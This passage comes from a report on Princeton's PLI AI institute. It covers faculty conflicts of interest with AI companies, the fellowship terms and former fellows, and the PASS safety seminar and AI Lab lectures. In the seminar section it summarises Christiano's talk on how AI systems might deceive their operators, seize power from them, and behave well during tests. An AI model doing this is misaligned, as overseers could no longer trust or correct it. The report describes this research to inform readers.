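A university can only study or advise on AI through its staff, but some of them have a stake. Princeton University was open about this at the time. The article that quoted Arora's remark also listed Google DeepMind Princeton among the university's strong collaborations and named Hazan as that group's head.

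Hazan's two current jobs raise the most direct concern, because he leads a university initiative on AI safety while directing a laboratory for Google, which develops and sells AI. If his researchers found a serious flaw in a Google model, he would have a duty to the university to let them publish it and a reason to worry about the effect on Google. There is no evidence that he has ever held back or softened a result. But such influence would be hard to see from outside, because it is more likely to affect which questions a group studies than what it reports.

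Funding and job prospects could have a similar effect on people who have no company job. Chen thanks nine companies, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, for supporting her group's research, along with public and charitable funders. Some companies have supported her students directly. A student who hopes to work at one of these firms might hesitate to publish a harsh evaluation of its model. But a group with nine corporate supporters does not depend on any one of them, and several of the nine compete with each other. That protects against favouritism towards a single company better than against views the whole industry shares, for instance on regulation.

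The case for company posts is that they give academics computing power and knowledge they otherwise lack. The leading companies have far more computing power than Princeton's 300 chips provide, and they keep many details of their best models secret. A professor who has spent a year at one of them will have a much better sense of how people build such models and which academic ideas fail in practice. Discussing recruitment in 2024, Hazan said that Google does not have laboratories "at every university", and he took its presence at Princeton as a sign of what the university could offer researchers.

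This argument is strong for research on how models work and weaker for independent scrutiny of the companies. The public benefits from what a professor learns inside a company only if the company lets the professor share it. Universities can also get some of this knowledge in other ways. In March 2025, Boaz Barak spoke to Henderson's seminar about a method for training OpenAI's o1 models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. Princeton students could question him about it without their professor taking a job at OpenAI.

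Other Princeton researchers see independence from industry as part of their purpose. Arvind Narayanan, then director of the Center for Information Technology Policy, told Princeton University in 2024 that most of computer science helps industry make technology work better, and that there was "nothing wrong with that", but he wanted part of the field to "hold power to account". His centre is separate from PLI, so its independence doesn't show whether PLI's members are independent. But people seeking advice from Princeton can turn to researchers without company posts.

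Arora's phrase therefore fairly describes who pays for PLI, but it is too generous when applied to everyone around it. Readers have to judge each professor separately, taking into account how the university and company jobs fit together. A year's leave, like Chen's, at least separates the two jobs in time, while Hazan does both at once.

Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with part of this. The National Science Foundation, which funds one of Narasimhan's projects until the end of 2027, requires large grant-holding institutions such as Princeton to enforce a written policy under which researchers disclose significant financial interests related to their work. The university must manage any conflict it finds. But a professor can satisfy such a rule by telling the university in confidence. Chen, Narasimhan and Hazan have made public little beyond job titles and dates. Outsiders don't know whether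 they hold shares in these companies, what they may publish about their work there, or what conditions Princeton attached to the posts.

Details of company ties matter most when academics advise governments. In May 2025, researchers from the AI Lab and the Center for Information Technology Policy sent the National Science Foundation their views on what AI research the federal government should prioritise. They introduced themselves in the comment as "academic researchers" (Princeton University, 2025). That description would also fit a professor who works for an AI company, so officials reading such advice would need to know about any company posts.

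## How does PLI hire fellows, and what talks does it hold?

Princeton recruits postdoctoral fellows specifically to work on PLI's research, whereas professors join PLI on top of their departmental jobs. A fellow earns $100,000 a year on a renewable one-year contract. PLI's most prominent talks were part of an online seminar on AI safety, which began in March 2024 and has probably ended. The AI Lab seems to have run most of the later lectures connected with PLI.

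### Applying for a fellowship

For the 2026 round, Princeton University asked applicants to submit a CV, a research statement, a cover letter and contact details for three references online. It guaranteed consideration to anyone who applied by 31 December 2025, when the review was due to start, but kept the right to screen some applications before or after that date.

Princeton expected applicants to have a doctorate and wanted "proven experience" in designing, understanding or engineering large AI models or their applications. Experience with applications could include, for example, adapting a language model to data from a chemistry lab. PLI's projects at the time covered language, images, code, mathematics and scientific data, and Princeton also named AI safety, fairness and alignment as a focus. Fellows have to work in person on campus, and the Dean of the Faculty must approve every offer.

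Besides the salary, fellows get benefits, an office and equipment, a yearly research budget and access to the 300-chip cluster. Princeton did not say how large the budget is. The cluster is probably the bigger attraction for someone who trains models, since few universities have anything like it.

Renewal after the first year depends on satisfactory performance and continued funding, so a fellow could do good work and still lose the job for lack of money. There is no public sign that this has happened at PLI.

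### What has changed since the first fellowship

PLI advertised its first fellowship in November 2023, before the AI Lab existed. Princeton University's *Princeton Language and Intelligence Postdoctoral Research Fellowship* (2023) sets out the fellowship's terms. By the next round, the AI Lab was making the appointments, as Princeton University told applicants for 2025.

| | First fellowship (2024 start) | 2025 round | 2026 round |
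|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Not stated; advertised as PLI's own fellowship | AI Lab | AI Lab |
| Salary | $100,000 | Not stated | $100,000 |
| Research money | $10,000 a year | Amount not stated | Amount not stated |
| Renewal after one year | Possible for a second year | Subject to performance and funding | Subject to performance and funding |
| Start of review | 1 December 2023 | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |

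The job changed less than the employer's name. Princeton still described fellows as part of the "core PLI team", and one copy of the 2026 advertisement lists PLI's own email address among the contact details, so PLI's staff probably still have some part in hiring. The salary was the same two years later, so inflation had slightly reduced its value. Princeton may still be paying the $10,000 for research, but applicants can no longer count on it based on the advertisement.

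Princeton also removed the two-year limit from the wording. That could let a fellow stay longer, but the new reference to funding makes the second year look less certain than it did in 2023. Princeton also stopped describing the fellowship as one for people who had just finished a doctorate or were about to. In 2023, it would choose candidates who were still writing their theses if they defended them before the appointment became final.

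In the 2023 advertisement, Princeton valued PLI's computing cluster at $9.6 million, so the $10 million computing budget from the launch was very probably for the cluster.

Princeton University left the first competition open until filled and set 1 December as the date for early consideration.

### Who the fellows are

Princeton has not published the size of any PLI cohort. The best public record is the list that Chen keeps of her own research group. It names two current PLI postdocs, Gabriel Sarch and Chengshuai Shi, without giving their topics, and six former ones:

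| Former PLI postdoc | Years in Chen's group | Next job |
|---|---|---|
| Alexis Chevalier | 2022–24, partly as a visiting postdoc | Cohere |
| Tanya Goyal | 2023–24 | Assistant professor, Cornell |
| Yong Lin | 2024–25 | Thinking Machines Lab, then Meta |
| Xi Ye | 2024–26 | Assistant professor, University of Alberta |
| Xingyu Fu | 2025–26 | Meta |
| Xinyi Wang | 2025–26 | Luma AI |

Chevalier and Goyal are listed as leaving in 2024, the year the first advertised fellowships began, so PLI evidently had postdocs before it had a formal programme for them. Ye stayed for two years, so Princeton does renew some appointments. The others who came after the programme began stayed for about a year, and the jobs they went to suggest that they left for something better rather than because Princeton declined to renew them.

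Kawin Ethayarajh was also a PLI fellow, though he is not on Chen's list and his faculty host is not public. He worked on what he calls "behavior-bound machine learning", the idea that the behaviour of workers, firms and states shapes machine learning as much as hardware and software do. He uses ideas from economics to describe that behaviour formally, then designs algorithms for real people rather than idealised ones. He is now at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, which credits him with Stanford Human Preferences, a large dataset showing which texts people prefer, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a widely used method for aligning language models with human feedback.

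Ethayarajh, Ye and Lin were all PLI fellows during the 2024–25 academic year. The total was probably higher than three, because PLI faculty other than Chen could also host fellows.

Counting Ethayarajh, three of the seven former fellows took university posts and four joined companies. On this small sample, the fellowship has only partly served PLI's aim of keeping AI expertise in the public sphere. It has trained new professors, but also given companies people with a year or two of experience on a large academic cluster. Anything those people published at Princeton is still public, and some of them might have gone straight to a company without the fellowship.

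### Research scientists and other fellows

In March 2026 Princeton University advertised a job for a research scientist at PLI. The salary was $135,000 to $145,000, which is 35 to 45 per cent more than a fellow's, and the term was three years instead of one. The scientist would hold the rank of associate research scholar, work with students and postdocs, and might teach part-time. Princeton asked for expertise in "an important part" of PLI's research agenda and gave applicants a month to apply, until 30 April.

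The gap in pay partly reflects seniority, but the length of the contract may matter as much to PLI. Some projects, such as building and maintaining an open model, need people who will still be there after the current fellows have left. A fellow on a one-year contract has to start looking for the next job within months of arriving.

The AI Lab also hires fellows who do not belong to PLI. In May 2026, the Center for Digital Humanities advertised societal AI fellowships for scholars who study AI as a "cultural technology", including its effects on literature, music, film and the visual arts. They too pay $100,000 for a renewable one-year term. Applicants needed a background in computational humanities or cultural analytics, which PLI's fellowship does not require.

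### The seminar on alignment and safety

The Princeton AI Alignment and Safety Seminar (PASS) was PLI's most visible attempt to bring outside researchers on AI risk to a wide audience. Its organisers seem to have hoped to start in January 2024. An early web page, Princeton University's *Princeton AI Alignment and Safety and Seminar*, has entries for 19 January and 2 February without titles or speakers. The first talk was on 19 March.

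Six professors organised the seminar: Chen, Hazan, Henderson, Mittal, the Princeton computer scientist Kai Li, and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. Yangsibo Huang was the lead student organiser, with a team of seven that included Mengzhou Xia and Lucy He from Chen's group. Malladi, then a doctoral student of Arora's, wrote that she ran both PASS and PLI's regular group meeting, and invited researchers who wanted to visit Princeton to offer a talk at either. It is unclear whether she took over from Huang or shared the work.

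The organisers included security, privacy, copyright, misinformation and legal compliance under safety. They included human oversight and the main ways of adjusting a trained model's behaviour, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, under alignment. They wanted researchers to present results and find collaborators.

The talks were online and open to anyone. In the invitation, *Paul Christiano* (2024), the organisers promised a livestream every two weeks, with questions from the audience and a recording afterwards. They announced six speakers:

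- Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit
- Aleksander Mądry, of OpenAI
- Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety
- Irene Solaiman, of the AI company Hugging Face
- John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI
- Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley

Christiano gave the first talk, "Catastrophic misalignment of large language models". Lawrence wrote in *Princeton AI Alignment and Safety Seminar (PASS)*, a notice to the computer science department's mailing list, that Christiano had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team and was an adviser to the UK AI Safety Institute and a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

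Christiano planned to describe two ways AI systems could become so misaligned that they would try to deceive the people operating them and take power from them. He did not name these paths in his abstract or give a probability for this outcome. He also planned to review the evidence for these risks, explain what researchers might learn over the next few years, and ask how anyone could become confident that the risk was under adequate control. That last question is particularly hard because a system trying to deceive its operators might behave well in the tests they use to check it.

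Mądry's talk, "AI Preparedness", was scheduled for a week later, on 26 March. Lawrence (2024) introduced him as head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks, evaluates and forecasts catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and helps to protect against them. Mądry, who was on leave from a professorship at MIT, planned to discuss how to benefit from rapid progress in AI while limiting its dangers, using his team's work as an example. The first two speakers therefore both focused on catastrophic risks, although the organisers had also included everyday problems like copyright and privacy.

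Christiano's talk took place, since the organisers posted a recording. Mądry's very probably did too, because Lawrence sent a reminder with the livestream link the day before. There is no public confirmation that any of the other four spoke, or that any PASS talk took place after March 2024.

The seminar may have continued after that. Malladi said she ran it on a page apparently written after May 2024, since it refers in the past tense to a workshop at a conference held that month. But the computer science department listed no PASS talks among PLI's 2025 events, and a fortnightly series would normally leave more records than this one has. If someone revives it, Hazan's new safety initiative would be as suitable a host as PLI.

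### Lectures under two names

The PASS notices listed PLI as the organiser. It is harder to tell who organised later lectures. Princeton Computer Science's *Princeton Language and Intelligence*, a web page of events the department has tagged with PLI's name, lists five talks from 2025. None of their titles includes PLI, and two include the AI Lab. Two other AI Lab lectures are not on that page: one by Eric Xing, president of Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, in Princeton University's *AI Lab Distinguished Lecture Series*, and one by Elif Ertekin of the University of Illinois, which Lawrence (2026) announced in *AI Lab Distinguished Lecture-Elif Ertekin*.

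| Date | Talk | Series name | Tagged PLI by the department? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2025 | Sanjeev Arora, "Just a Parrot?" | Large AI Model Lecture Series | Yes |
| 4 March 2025 | "Can Machines Become Conscious?" | Large Language Model Lecture Series | Yes |
| 7 March 2025 | Eric Xing on AI models of biology | AI Lab Distinguished Lecture Series | No |
| 4 April 2025 | "Hallucination in Text Summarization" | Distinguished Lecture Series | Yes |
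| 2 May 2025 | Google DeepMind's work on scientific discovery | AI Lab Distinguished Lecture Series | Yes |
| 24 October 2025 | Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity | AI Lab Founders Talk Series | Yes |
| 24 April 2026 | Elif Ertekin on simulating materials | AI Lab Distinguished Lecture Series | No |

The first two talks are the most likely to be PLI's own, because PLI's subject is large AI models. Their series names differ slightly but probably refer to the same series. Arora gave the February talk for a non-technical audience. According to Princeton Computer Science's *Large AI Model Lecture Series*, he meant to challenge the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", a critics' term for systems that only mimic human text. He used recent research to explain how models learn, reason and improve themselves, and argued that students and teachers need to understand how fast this is changing.

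The April 2025 lecture on text summarisation was probably the AI Lab's. Its series name includes neither PLI nor the AI Lab, but Princeton also used the plain "distinguished" label for Xing's lecture, together with the AI Lab's name. These lectures cover much more than language models. For example, Ertekin's was about whether to build known physical laws into AI simulations of materials, and its link for more information led to the website of AI for Accelerating Invention, one of PLI's sister initiatives.

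The department's tag is weak evidence of who ran an event. The department filed the Srinivas talk, part of the Founders Talk Series, under PLI, but Princeton University's *AI Lab Founders Series* (2025) lists the AI Lab as the sponsor. The connection with PLI was the interviewer, Karthik Narasimhan, whom Princeton Computer Science's *AI Lab Founders Talk Series* identified as associate director of PLI. Chen has the same title, so PLI has had at least two associate directors, though perhaps not at the same time.

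The AI Lab launched that series in October 2025 to bring industry leaders to campus. The first announced guests were co-founders of Perplexity and Sierra. Narasimhan was Sierra's head of research by December. Only people affiliated with Princeton could attend the talk by Perplexity co-founder Srinivas. AI for Accelerating Invention (2025) ran a separate series on start-up founders over Zoom in February, which was not connected to PLI.

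The AI Lab has also presented PLI to people outside the university. It held an evening at a Morgan Stanley office in New York, with short talks on the lab's first three initiatives and time to meet the faculty. The events newsletter GarysGuide (2026) gives the date as 8 May 2026. Guests needed the lab's approval to attend.
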